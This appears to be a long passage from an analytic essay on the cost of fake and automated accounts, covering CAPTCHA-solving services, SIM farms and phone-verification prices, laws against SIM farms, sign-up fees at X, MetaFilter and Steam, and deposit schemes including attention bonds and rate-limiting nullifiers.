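| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63% | 18 seconds |

Some services passed reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile in 4 to 11 seconds, which suggests that they used software. Others took 40 to 90 seconds, and Ousat and colleagues think these used human workers or real browsers.

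Three of the seven services never reached reCAPTCHA v3's default passing score of 0.5. The other four reached it in 26%, 30%, 41% and 63% of trials, for an average of 23% across all seven. Ousat and colleagues explain that a service can supply the answer to a puzzle, but not the browsing history and other signs of an ordinary visitor that go into the score. This is plausible, though it doesn't explain why the services beat Turnstile every time, since Turnstile also relies on background checks. The finding matters because reCAPTCHA v3 is widely used. Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four products on 35,786 popular sites, and 67% of those sites used v3.

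Even at a success rate of 23%, the cost per success, c / s, is small. The service that passed 63% of the time charged at most $3 per 1,000, or about half a cent per success. At their highest list prices, the other three services that sometimes passed cost between 0.5 and 1.7 cents per success. A low success rate protects a site only if failing has another consequence for the attacker, such as a blocked address or a demand for a phone number. The browser agents that Ousat and colleagues also tested had different strengths and weaknesses, which depended heavily on the browser and account they used.

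### A ceiling on the price of a puzzle

General-purpose models can solve many puzzles, but using them in bulk has been expensive. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that the puzzle types models handle well cost less than 10 cents per success, and that six harder types cost 10 to 100 times as much. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports that an earlier solver built on GPT-4o solved 60.7% of puzzles from 26 types at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per success. Services that use human solvers still charge a steady $1 to $4 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, according to *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026).

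A new kind of puzzle can make solving CAPTCHAs much more expensive for a model. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (2026) presents CAPTCHAs that rely on motion, with a moving background to confuse agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15.3% of 600 puzzles at a total cost of about $60, or 65 cents per success. Gemini 3 Flash did equally badly but cost far less. When the moving background was removed, Gemini solved 63% at about one cent per success.

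| Method | Price or cost per 1,000 solutions |
|---|---|
| Eight services in 2009–10 (Motoyama and colleagues) | $1 to $20 |
| Human services in 2026 (*ThermoCAPTCHA*) | $1 to $4 |
| Seven services in 2026 (Ousat and colleagues) | $0.10 to $5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on motion puzzles, still background | about $10 |
| GPT-4o solver on 26 types (*Robot Visions*) | about $40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on motion puzzles, moving background | about $49 |
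| Claude Opus 4.6 on motion puzzles, moving background | about $650 |

An operator can avoid the prices at the bottom of the table by buying answers from a service whose workers easily solve the puzzles that are too hard for the agent's model. The operator therefore pays the model's cost or the workers' price, whichever is lower. Puzzles designed to defeat AI can at best bring the cost back up to what people charge.

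People charge very little to solve CAPTCHAs because each one takes little time. At 2010 rates of $0.75 per 1,000, a worker who needed 10 to 13 seconds per CAPTCHA earned 21 to 27 cents an hour. For the labour in a single solution to cost even one cent at that wage, the puzzle would have to take two to three minutes, and every honest visitor would have to spend that time too.

These price differences hardly matter to an operator opening one account for one agent, since even 65 cents may be worth paying. Someone opening thousands of accounts has more reason to care about the price, and can buy from the cheapest suppliers.

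### What a CAPTCHA still does

Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs should not be judged by whether they stop all automated access. In 2010 an attacker could get past a million of them for $1,000, or a tenth of a cent each. Even that price makes abuse unprofitable if it earns less per CAPTCHA. An advertising link on a blog that hardly anyone reads may not be worth that much, so a CAPTCHA may be all the protection the owner needs.

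Email spam was worth more, with one estimate putting the revenue from advertising medicines at about $0.00001 per message. At $1 per 1,000 solutions, a spammer would recover the cost of a new account's CAPTCHA after 100 messages. Goodman and Rounthwaite had assumed that one message in 1,000 would draw a complaint and close the account, so on their figures an average account would have earned ten times the cost of solving its CAPTCHA. They had also assumed that a CAPTCHA cost a spammer up to 2 cents, 20 times what the cheapest services charged six years later. However, the revenue estimate came from a different kind of spam. Messages sent from webmail accounts are more likely to arrive and may have earned considerably more.

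hCaptcha (2026) defends its product on similar grounds in a February post on its own site. The company says that CAPTCHAs reduce the volume of attacks by making them slower and more expensive, and that it quickly changes or drops any challenge that software starts to solve. It reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% after a site installs its enterprise version.

This is a vendor's claim, and the post leaves out how many sites it covers and how the company counts attacks. The enterprise version also includes invisible detection, so the puzzles may account for only part of the fall. A large drop is still believable, because many bots, like the crawlers that Anubis stops, fail at any obstacle their developers haven't prepared for, and some attackers will move on to an easier site. Ousat and colleagues' results also offer some support, since only two of the seven services sold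 hCaptcha solutions. But one of those two passed the hard version in every trial, for about $2 per 1,000 solutions, so a determined customer would have had no trouble getting through.

For such a customer, the price of a solution matters only relative to the price of a finished account. The forum spammer described earlier spends 10 cents on each sign-up attempt, and half of the attempts succeed. If the forum adds a CAPTCHA that costs half a cent to solve, the top of the 2026 price range, the cost per account rises from 20 cents to 21 and the profit falls from 30 cents to 29. A firm that pays people to answer surveys gets even less protection, because a one-dollar reward would cover 200 solutions. The hired worker solves only the CAPTCHA, so a program can still answer the survey.

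Motoyama and colleagues give only one account price, an anecdotal figure in a footnote. Sellers on the underground market typically asked $8 per 1,000 Gmail accounts. CAPTCHA solutions sold for $1 to $2 per 1,000, so they accounted for between an eighth and a quarter of that price. This shows that Google's CAPTCHA had not made accounts expensive. Google then began to require a code sent by text message for suspicious sign-ups, such as several from the same IP address. After that, according to Motoyama and colleagues, Gmail accounts were hard to find at any price.

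## How much does a phone number add to the cost of a fake account?

Google's text-message codes raised the price of its accounts on the underground market but did not end the trade. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) found in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* that by 2013 merchants were advertising phone-verified Google accounts for 3 to 50 cents each, roughly 4 to 60 times the earlier price of $8 per 1,000.

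A site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Anyone can open a dozen email addresses for free, but a mobile number normally comes with a SIM card that somebody has to buy, and most people have only one or two. A number also helps a site enforce a ban, because a user whose number is blocked needs another one to come back. The code that a site texts to the number shows only that whoever is signing up can read texts sent there. Software can do that too, so the code can't confirm, as sites intend it to, that a person is signing up.

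### One SIM card, hundreds of platforms

A SIM farm supplies numbers without needing a person, or even a phone, for each one. Its customers usually rent a number just long enough to receive one code from one platform. The seller can then rent the same number to someone signing up elsewhere, because each platform has a record only of the numbers its own users have registered.

Anton Dek, a Cambridge researcher who studies this market, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, sellers recover the cost of the card from codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the many smaller platforms. If a card costs $5 and the seller sells one code for each of 500 platforms at 10 cents, the card brings in $50. This hurts small forums, because once codes for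 the big platforms have paid for the card, one more code costs the seller almost nothing.

According to the security news site CyberScoop, police in Latvia seized 1,200 SIM boxes holding 40,000 active cards in an October 2025 raid on a service that had supplied phone numbers to people in more than 80 countries. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million accounts, according to an official estimate reported by The Record, another security news site. That is about 1,200 accounts for each active card. The true number per card must be lower because such a service replaces its cards over time, but each card was clearly used for many accounts.

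Some sellers do without SIM cards. They can rent virtual numbers cheaply by the thousand from companies that provide internet phone services to businesses. Others use other people's phones. Trend Micro, a security company, describes verification services that relied on infected Android phones in *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws*. The seller doesn't have to buy a SIM card, and the number belongs to a real customer of a phone company.

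### What merchants charged from 2012 to 2014

Twitter did not require a phone number in 2012, so the price of a fake Twitter account then is a baseline for the cost without one. With Twitter's permission, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents, with a median of 4 cents. Email confirmation added less than 2 cents to the average price, which was 3 cents without it and 4.7 cents with it.

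A phone number added much more. Facebook accounts sold for about 10 cents without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it, so verification added 35 cents to $1.40. Sellers advertised verifications alone at 25 cents each, or 10 to 15 cents for orders of 100,000, so much of the difference must have gone to other work or profit. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts and warn that some of the other offers may have been scams. They also write that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts. That figure matches the ratio of the highest Facebook price ($1.50) to the lowest Twitter price (1 cent), so it greatly overstates what a phone number usually added.

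The study also showed that advertised prices can hide large changes in the cost of a working account. At the end of the study, Twitter suspended 95% of the accounts that the 27 merchants had registered, including unsold stock. The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more. Prices had hardly changed, but 90% of the new accounts were already suspended when they arrived. At the median price of 4 cents, a working account therefore cost about 40 cents, unless the merchant replaced the suspended ones. Two weeks later, 54% of another batch arrived suspended, which lowered the cost of a working account to about 9 cents.

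A second study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, looked at phone-verified accounts directly. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, working with Google, tracked the prices of 14 merchants and bought 4,695 Google accounts in two rounds. Prices ranged from $85 to $500 per 1,000 accounts, or 8.5 to 50 cents each. Every account in the first round worked on delivery, but Google had disabled 68% of them within a month, so a buyer needed about three accounts for each one that lasted a month.

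The researchers examined the phone numbers behind 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. US numbers made up 27%, Indian numbers 22% and Indonesian numbers 12%. Almost a quarter of the accounts used internet phone services, and a single US carrier, Bandwidth.com, accounted for a fifth of the total. Some of these services gave out free numbers, and merchants could at one time combine two of them to get 25 Google accounts for the price of solving one CAPTCHA. Google later closed this route, which had supplied 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts it disabled between October and January.

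Most of the other numbers came from ordinary mobile carriers in the countries where many CAPTCHA workers lived. SIM cards sold there for 14 to 42 cents each, and buyers could also pay someone about 20 cents to receive a code and pass it on. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) suggests that the short-lived Indian and Indonesian numbers came from "human verification farms", where people relayed codes as a job.

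The market price of Google accounts fell by 30–40% while the free numbers were available. In January, Google blocked the internet numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA. It also limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to verifying one account each, down from five. A SIM card costing 14 to 42 cents adds 3 to 8 cents to the cost of each account if it can verify five, and its full price if it can verify only one.

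Prices went back to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used Bandwidth.com numbers, down from 80%, and the merchants had begun to use internet phone services that hadn't appeared in the earlier data. The researchers had no comparison group, so something else could have moved the price. But it is hard to think of another cause that would explain why the price fell when the free numbers became available and recovered when Google shut them out, while the merchants who charged more than $150 per 1,000 accounts kept their prices steady throughout.

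Blocking Bandwidth.com, the worst carrier, would have shut out legitimate users, who made up 41% of the people who verified with its numbers. At the big Indian, Indonesian and Nigerian carriers, at least 91% were legitimate. Google's limit of one account per number was a good compromise, because a merchant has to buy a new number for each account while an ordinary person pays nothing extra.

The study also found that abusers kept access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept it for about a month. Sending a second code some days after sign-up would therefore catch many rented numbers, although merchants could respond by renting numbers for longer and charging more. The second code would also affect accounts that merchants had registered in advance. On Twitter, the median account had been in stock for 31 days before its sale, so a tougher sign-up page would not have affected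 it.

### The Cambridge index

Both studies covered one platform for less than a year. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) now tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the index to the scientific literature and analysed prices from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

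| Country | Average price across platforms | Platform | Average price across countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The university's announcement lists the Facebook price under "Meta". This presumably means Facebook alone, because Instagram and WhatsApp have prices of their own.

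Even 8 cents is 16 times the highest price that Ousat and colleagues found for a CAPTCHA solution in 2026. Code prices seem to have changed little since 2012. A code cost 10 to 25 cents in 2012–13 and about 20 cents in 2014, and the recent averages for the US and UK are in the same range before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because each study followed different sellers.

To build the index, the team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the ten largest. Only four or five supply the prices at any one time. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, each average gives more weight to codes that vendors have in larger supply, so cheap, plentiful codes pull the averages down. This may be why the typical price given in the same document, around 50 cents a code, is well above the average for most platforms in the table.

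The prices are also for codes offered for sale, which don't always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If the two charged the same price and gave no refunds, a working account would cost more than four times as much through the first. Some platforms also respond to a failed attempt by banning the IP address it came from.

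Dek attributes much of this gap to the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. Many platforms reject virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying the company that rents them out, while a number on an ordinary carrier's SIM card looks like any other customer's. The team suspected that one of the larger vendors sold virtual numbers, so the index probably understates the cost of getting a code that a strict platform will accept.

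### What makes a number expensive

Japan's average price is almost 50 times Britain's. The Cambridge team points to the price of SIM cards and to rules requiring buyers to show photo ID. Both explanations make sense, because a SIM farm has to recover what it spends on cards, and an ID check makes it harder for one buyer to collect thousands of cards, even if they are cheap.

Japan and Australia have both expensive SIM cards and identity rules, so their average prices can't show how much each contributes. The countries may also differ in how many people want local numbers and in which platforms' verification codes vendors sell. Dek says that fake accounts cost more in countries with more expensive SIM cards, but that correlation would exist even if identity rules had no effect. A better test would track one country's prices before and after it introduced identity checks and compare them with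 prices in countries whose rules didn't change.

Even if regulation explains Japan's prices, it protects a site only from fake accounts that use Japanese numbers. The forum spammer from earlier pays 10 cents per sign-up attempt, succeeds half the time and earns 50 cents from each account. Suppose the forum starts requiring a phone code, and every attempt uses up a number. With British numbers at 10 cents each, an account costs the spammer 40 cents and still makes a 10-cent profit. With US numbers at 26 cents, it costs 72 cents and loses money. The forum could stop this spammer by accepting only US numbers, but that would shut out honest members who live abroad. If it accepts numbers from any country, the spammer will buy the cheapest ones that work.

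WhatsApp and Telegram partly avoid this problem because other users can see which country a number comes from. A stranger who claims to live in Tokyo but writes from a Russian number looks suspicious, so someone who wants to influence people in a particular country needs local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered with a Russian number can post about American politics without most readers noticing.

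The two messaging apps also have far higher prices than the social networks, with WhatsApp averaging more than 12 times as much as Facebook. Visible numbers may be one reason, but they can't fully explain the gap, because these prices are averages over all countries and a visible number doesn't make a cheap country's SIM cards more expensive. Scammers may earn more from a messaging account, or the apps may be better at rejecting virtual numbers. High demand doesn't guarantee a high price, since Dek names Facebook as one of the apps in greatest demand and its codes are among the cheapest.

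Elections provide some evidence that visible numbers matter. The Cambridge team examined code prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices in the country about to vote rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The team found no link between prices and elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. We would expect this pattern if influence campaigns were buying local numbers, but the buyers can't be identified from prices alone. Scammers or commercial marketers might also be more active before a vote.

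The election-time price rise is too small to deter a campaign. At the average WhatsApp price, a thousand accounts would cost about $1,170 instead of $1,020. For a campaign that needs local numbers, being in an expensive country adds far more to the cost than buying at election time.

### Bans and police raids

The UK has banned SIM farms. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and the ban took effect six months later. It covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or interchangeably (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). The Home Office set out two offences in its impact assessment, possessing a SIM farm and supplying one. Someone who has a good reason for owning a device, or a supplier who has made adequate checks on a customer, commits no offence. Courts in England and Wales can set a fine of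 any size, while those in Scotland and Northern Ireland can go no higher than £5,000.

The ban should make it riskier to run a SIM farm in Britain, but a farm doesn't need to be in the country whose numbers it sells. The Latvian service bought SIM cards from dozens of countries, and a British card works in a SIM box in Riga if the network allows roaming. Virtual numbers don't need a SIM box, so they probably fall outside the ban as well.

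It is too early to tell whether the ban has raised the price of British numbers, since it has been in force for little more than a month. The Cambridge team says its index can track the effect, and its daily updates should make comparison with other countries simple. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the evidence behind proposed UK laws, assessed the SIM farm ban together with three other measures in the bill. It rated the government's plan for monitoring and evaluating them "very weak" and asked for specific measures of success.

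British authorities have mostly treated SIM farms as a source of scam texts. When the ban took effect, the phone company VodafoneThree announced that its information had helped police make eight arrests and recover more than a million stolen card details. In *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, Baldock (2026) quotes a National Crime Agency official as saying that the farms also let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts". In July 2026 the regulator Ofcom told networks to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. That limit may do nothing to prevent fake accounts, because a SIM can receive sign-up codes without sending any messages.

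Networks may do better by looking for the SIM farms' own traffic. GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade association, describes a project with Virginia Tech that simulates a phone network and trains software to recognise farms, partly by finding many SIM cards that behave alike. This could help against cards that only receive codes, since they still have to connect to the network. In February the project was still building and refining its detectors, and a detector that works in a simulation may do worse against farm owners who change their habits to avoid it.

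Police can also take a large supplier off the market at once. The Latvian raid led to seven arrests, and Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports that the authorities also took down five servers. The authorities announced figures for arrests, equipment and victims' losses, but these don't show whether codes became harder to buy. Any effect may be short, since merchants were selling working Twitter accounts again within two weeks of Twitter's purge. A raid might have a longer effect because a SIM farm takes longer to rebuild than a stock of accounts, but the farm's competitors can sell to its customers in the meantime.

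Russia provides the clearest sign that a law can affect this market. It recently banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling codes for Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. Since the vendors withdrew only Russian numbers, the law is a much more likely cause than a general supply problem. But vendors based in Russia went on selling numbers from other countries. Russian codes had been the cheapest of the five countries in the table, but a buyer who didn't need a Russian number could switch to a British one, which had cost an average of two cents more.

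## Do fees and deposits keep automated accounts out?

Charging a fee lets a site set the price of a fake account itself. If it asks for a phone number instead, the price depends on the market for verification codes, and a supply of cheap SIM cards can bring it down.

A card payment also ties the account to somebody a bank has identified, because banks check who their customers are. A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet may not do this. The Philippine technology site NoypiGeeks reports that X made this argument for its own fee, saying that anyone who wanted another bot account would need another payment method. This could matter more than the price. A spammer may easily afford a thousand $1 fees and still struggle to find a thousand cards, provided the site accepts each card only once. But cards only loosely limit the number of accounts per person, since many people hold several cards and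 some banks issue disposable numbers.

### X's one-dollar fee and its paid badge

In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) began testing a fee for new accounts opened on its website in New Zealand and the Philippines. According to X's *Not A Bot* (2023), new users had to verify a phone number and then pay about $1 a year to post, like or reply. Those who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts.

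Elon Musk, X's owner, said the fee would not stop bots completely but would make it "1000X harder" to manipulate the platform (Fortune, 2023). The price alone could not have that effect. In the Cambridge index, a verification code for X cost 10 cents on average, so an extra dollar makes an account about 11 times as expensive. Musk's figure could be right only if spammers found it extremely hard to get payment methods.

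X promised to share results "soon" but seems never to have published any. According to The Nightly's *X plans to charge new users to post, Elon Musk says*, Musk called a small fee "the only way to curb the relentless onslaught of bots" in April 2024, because AI could easily pass tests meant to detect it. The fee then still applied only in the two trial countries, and Musk suggested it might apply only to a new user's first three months.

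MacRumors (2024) pointed out that spammers could pay the fee, or open many accounts and wait three months. Account merchants already hold accounts for weeks before selling them. A three-month wait would force them to keep a larger stock and risk losing it in a purge, but they would avoid the fee of a dollar per account.

X also sells a verification badge, which originally cost $8 a month, or 96 times the Not A Bot fee over a year. Even at that price, many impostors appeared when the badge went on sale, and a researcher quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Musk's X tests $1 fee for new users* (2023) said that it had not deterred bots. This is probably because the badge also raises what an account can earn. It makes an impostor more convincing, and paying accounts can receive money for posts that go viral. At $8 a month, the badge costs about 27 cents a day, so it is worth buying for a bot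 that earns more than that from it.

Automation has persisted on X. In July 2026 the company removed 42,000 accounts that used AI chatbots to reply to people, according to *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026). That total doesn't separate paying accounts from free ones, so it doesn't show how well the badge works as a filter. In October X added a check on whether suspicious profiles have a human user, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X would have had little need for this check if payments had solved the problem.

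### Five dollars at MetaFilter and Steam

MetaFilter, a discussion site founded in 1999, has charged a one-time joining fee of $5 since November 2004. *Deliberate Barriers to User Participation on MetaFilter*, by Pileggi, Morrison and Bruckman, describes how the fee came about. The founder, Matt Haughey, had been limiting sign-ups, at times to 20 a day, because he couldn't moderate a faster-growing site. When he stopped sign-ups altogether, people began selling accounts on eBay, and he saw one invitation sell for $100. He then reopened registration with the fee, which ended the black market and brought in more new members that month than in any other.

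The $100 sale suggests a strict quota can make an account far more expensive than a fee. But a quota also shuts out honest people who would pay $5.

Haughey said the fee was "mostly a disincentive for spammers and jerks of the internet". Pileggi and colleagues interviewed 11 members and received 123 usable answers when they asked on the site why people had paid. Many wanted to use the site's advice section or admired its discussions, and several thought the fee kept troublemakers away. These are the opinions of people who paid, so they leave out anyone the fee put off, honest or not.

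New members must also wait a week and comment three times before they can start a thread on the main page, and human moderators watch what they do, so it is impossible to tell how much of MetaFilter members' good behaviour comes from the $5 fee. According to New Public, a newsletter about online communities, the barriers are meant partly to combat spam and bots but mainly to make newcomers learn how the site works.

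Steam, an online games store, uses a spending threshold instead. Steam's *Limited User Accounts* explains that users must spend at least $5 in the store before they can send friend requests, post links or trade items. When Valve, which owns Steam, introduced the rule, it said that abusive accounts typically "have no investment in their longevity" (SiliconANGLE, 2015).

A $5 spending threshold is easier on honest people than a fee. Someone who came to buy a $20 game meets it at no extra cost, while a spammer has to spend $5 on every account. Games received as gifts don't count, so a spammer can't use them to qualify dummy accounts. However, the threshold only works on sites that sell something, which most forums don't. It also gives phishers a reason to steal accounts that have already met it.

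Small sites have begun charging because of AI. TravelFeed, a travel-writing site, announced that it would charge for new accounts after getting dozens of fake sign-ups a day. It said that AI had made CAPTCHAs and email confirmation trivial to pass, and that its volunteers could not review 50 spam posts for every real one. A charge suits such a site well. The forum spammer described earlier earns 50 cents per account, so even a $1 fee would make spamming unprofitable. But the same fee would do little to deter someone whose program earns $1 from every survey it answers.

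No one seems to have done a controlled evaluation of any of these charges. A good one would charge randomly chosen newcomers, then compare them with the uncharged newcomers on how much abuse came from each group and how many honest people gave up. X could have learned something by comparing its two trial countries with similar ones, but if it did, it hasn't published the results.

### When somebody else pays

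A spammer who pays with a stolen card avoids both effects of a fee, because the money and the identity the bank has checked are the victim's. The spammer pays only for the card details, which may also cover purchases on many other sites. Stolen card details are plentiful, as the haul from the British SIM farm raids showed. A $1 sign-up fee can even attract card thieves, who use small purchases to test whether a card still works.

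On Steam, an account loses the features it had gained if a bank reverses a payment and the account's total falls below $5. This works against an account that would otherwise keep sending spam for months, but not against one that finishes its work before the cardholder reads the next statement.

### A refundable charge on email from strangers

A site that uses a fee has to charge everybody, because it can't tell at sign-up who will turn out to be a spammer. With a deposit, the site can see how a user behaves before deciding whether to keep the money.

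Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed an "attention bond" for email. Each recipient sets an amount that strangers must deposit to get a message through. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the money or returns it, and can exempt welcome senders from future bonds. The sender's expected cost is the bond multiplied by the chance of losing it. Senders know what is in their messages, so those who expect to annoy people have a reason not to write.

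Loder and colleagues showed mathematically that requiring senders to post a bond, which the recipient can keep, would in some circumstances do better than a perfect spam filter. Suppose an advertisement is worth 50 cents to the sender and wastes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time. A perfect filter blocks it. If the recipient instead reads it and keeps a 20-cent bond, the sender is still 30 cents better off and the recipient gains 10 cents.

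Their paper doesn't test the idea, but it cites an experiment by Kraut and colleagues on postage for email. Charging made senders more selective, and a charge per message reduced traffic more than a flat charge for access. Recipients did not treat paid messages as more valuable. The experiment is evidence that prices change how people send email, but it doesn't show how a bot's operator would respond.

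The weak point is that the recipient decides whether to keep the bond and gains the money by keeping it. Loder and colleagues give several reasons to return it. For instance, returning a bond shows the sender that the recipient is interested, and a reputation for keeping bonds will put off other worthwhile senders. But these reasons don't restrain a recipient who never wants to hear from anyone again.

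John Levine, who writes about email policy, discussed this weakness in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008). He expected swindlers to trick people into writing to them and pocket the bonds, and fake banks to issue bonds they would never pay. He also noted that $2 could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) added that hijacked computers, which had defeated proof-of-work, could also undermine bonds, because a spammer may be able to put up the computer owner's money.

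### What a deposit costs, and whom

Suppose a site takes a deposit D, and a user has a probability q of forfeiting it. The expected loss from forfeiture is D × q. The user also goes without the money for T years, during which it could have earned interest at a yearly rate r. That costs D × r × T, so the expected cost of the deposit is

**D × (q + r × T)**

A flat fee of $1 costs an attacker and an honest user the same, but a deposit can cost the attacker more. With a $10 deposit and an annual interest rate of 5%, an attacker whose account lasts a month and has an 80% chance of forfeiting the deposit loses an average of $10 × (0.8 + 0.05/12), or about $8.04. An honest user who stays for a year and has a 1% chance of losing the deposit by mistake loses an average of $10 × (0.01 + 0.05), or $0.60.

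It would take a flat fee of 30 cents per account to remove the forum spammer's profit. A deposit of 37.5 cents would also remove it if the spammer had an 80% chance of forfeiting the deposit. An honest member who stays for a year would lose only about 2 cents, so a deposit can work where no flat fee would.

All of this depends on the two values of q, as the table shows for the $10 deposit.

| User | Chance of forfeiting (q) | Time held (T) | Expected cost |
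|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, usually caught | 80% | 1 month | $8.04 |
| Attacker, rarely caught | 5% | 1 month | $0.54 |
| Honest user, few mistakes | 1% | 1 year | $0.60 |
| Honest user, more mistakes | 5% | 1 year | $1.00 |

An attacker whom the site catches only one time in twenty pays less on average than an honest user, who leaves the deposit there for longer. If the site wrongly takes the deposits of 5% of honest users, honest users would do as well on average with the $1 fee. So a deposit separates attackers from honest users only as well as the site can recognise abuse. It makes a good detector more effective, since an attacker who is caught loses $10 along with the account, but it can't make up for a bad detector. An AI agent that posts plausible comments under an invented name may never do anything that looks like abuse, in which case its operator gets the deposit back and can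 use it for the next account.

Holding deposits for longer helps a little. Each extra month costs an honest user 4 cents in interest on a $10 deposit and gives moderators more time to see how the account is being used.

The formula also assumes that everyone faces the same interest rate. An honest user's cost rises from $0.60 to $3.10 if they have to borrow the $10 at 30% a year. Some people don't have $10 to spare, however likely they are to get it back.

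### Rate-limiting nullifiers

Cryptocurrency systems also use deposits, which their developers call stakes, and they call taking a stake away "slashing". The user locks the stake in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under fixed rules. If the rules concern something software can prove, nobody has to judge whether a user deserves to lose the money.

A rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) applies this to one offence, sending more messages than a set limit, such as three a minute. It was designed for anonymous groups, where spam is particularly hard to control. The original proposal, *Semaphore RLN, rate limiting nullifier*, pointed out that a group can't punish a rule-breaker if it can't connect the message to a member. *What is Rate-Limiting Nullifier*, by PSE, a team that the Ethereum Foundation supports, explains how RLN gets around this problem.

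1. On joining, a member's software picks a secret number and computes its hash. The member sends the hash and the stake to the smart contract, which adds the hash to a public list of members. Nobody can work out the secret from the hash.
2. For each message, the software defines a straight line, y = secret + slope × x. It gets the slope by hashing the secret together with the current minute and the message's number, which has to be 0, 1 or 2. A member therefore has three lines to use each minute.
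3. The software hashes the text of the message to get a value for x, calculates y, and sends this point along with the message. It also sends a hash of the slope, which is the nullifier.
4. With these goes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the sender is on the list, that the message number is within the limit and that the point lies on the correct line. It doesn't show which member sent the message.
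5. A member who sends a fourth message in the same minute has to reuse a number, and so a line. The nullifier then appears twice, which everyone can see, and the two messages give two points on one line.
6. Two points are enough to work out the line, and the line gives away the secret. Anyone who calculates it can remove the member from the list and collect the stake.

In PSE's example, the secret is 30 and the slope is 5. One message reveals the point (5, 55), which could lie on any number of lines, so the secret is safe. A second message on the same line reveals (8, 70). Between the two points, y rises by 15 and x by 3, so the slope must be 5 and the secret is 55 − 5 × 5 = 30. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

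Withdrawals take effect only after a delay, to stop a spammer from breaking the limit and withdrawing the stake before anyone else claims it. The contract also keeps part of every slashed stake as a fee, because spammers could otherwise report themselves from another address and get all their money back. PSE recommends destroying the fee.

*Rate Limiting Nullifiers (RLN) Explained* (Lipska, 2026) describes how Status Network, a blockchain, uses RLN to limit transactions without charging for each one. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) extends RLN to memberships that several parties control together.

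q is close to 1 for members who break the limit and close to zero for everyone else. No bot detector comes near that accuracy, but the mechanism achieves it by ignoring what the messages contain. A spammer who stays within the limit never forfeits the stake and pays only the interest, which is 50 cents a year on $10. With a limit of one message a minute, that covers 525,600 messages at about 0.0001 cents each. The cheapest spammers that Goodman and Rounthwaite knew of charged their clients 25 times as much.

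PSE's contract lets one person register many times, and a larger stake can buy a higher limit. PSE suggests using the mechanism for votes, with a limit of one vote per member in each election. That would stop a member from voting twice, but anyone with enough money could join as a thousand members and get every stake back afterwards.

### Who decides, and who keeps the money

Most of what a human-only channel is meant to prevent can't be proved by calculation, so somebody has to judge whether a post is spam or whether a program wrote a survey answer. On most sites that will be the platform. If the platform also keeps forfeited deposits, it has a financial interest in finding people guilty. With a million honest users and a $10 deposit, wrongly punishing an additional 1% of them would bring in $100,000.

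*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a two-part deposit for people who want to use an AI service anonymously. Anyone who can prove that a user spent the same credit twice may claim the first part, much as with a rate-limiting nullifier. The second part covers breaches of the provider's rules, such as asking a model for help with building a weapon. The provider can destroy this money but can't collect it. The blockchain publicly records each time the provider destroys a deposit, so outsiders can see how often it punishes its users.

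This stops providers from profiting from false accusations, but it doesn't prevent the accusations. A careless provider that destroys an innocent user's deposit loses nothing, except perhaps some of its reputation. The provider doesn't have to supply evidence, and the user has no way to appeal. Users may also lose their anonymity before their first request because paying the deposit is a public transaction, as one reply in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion points out.

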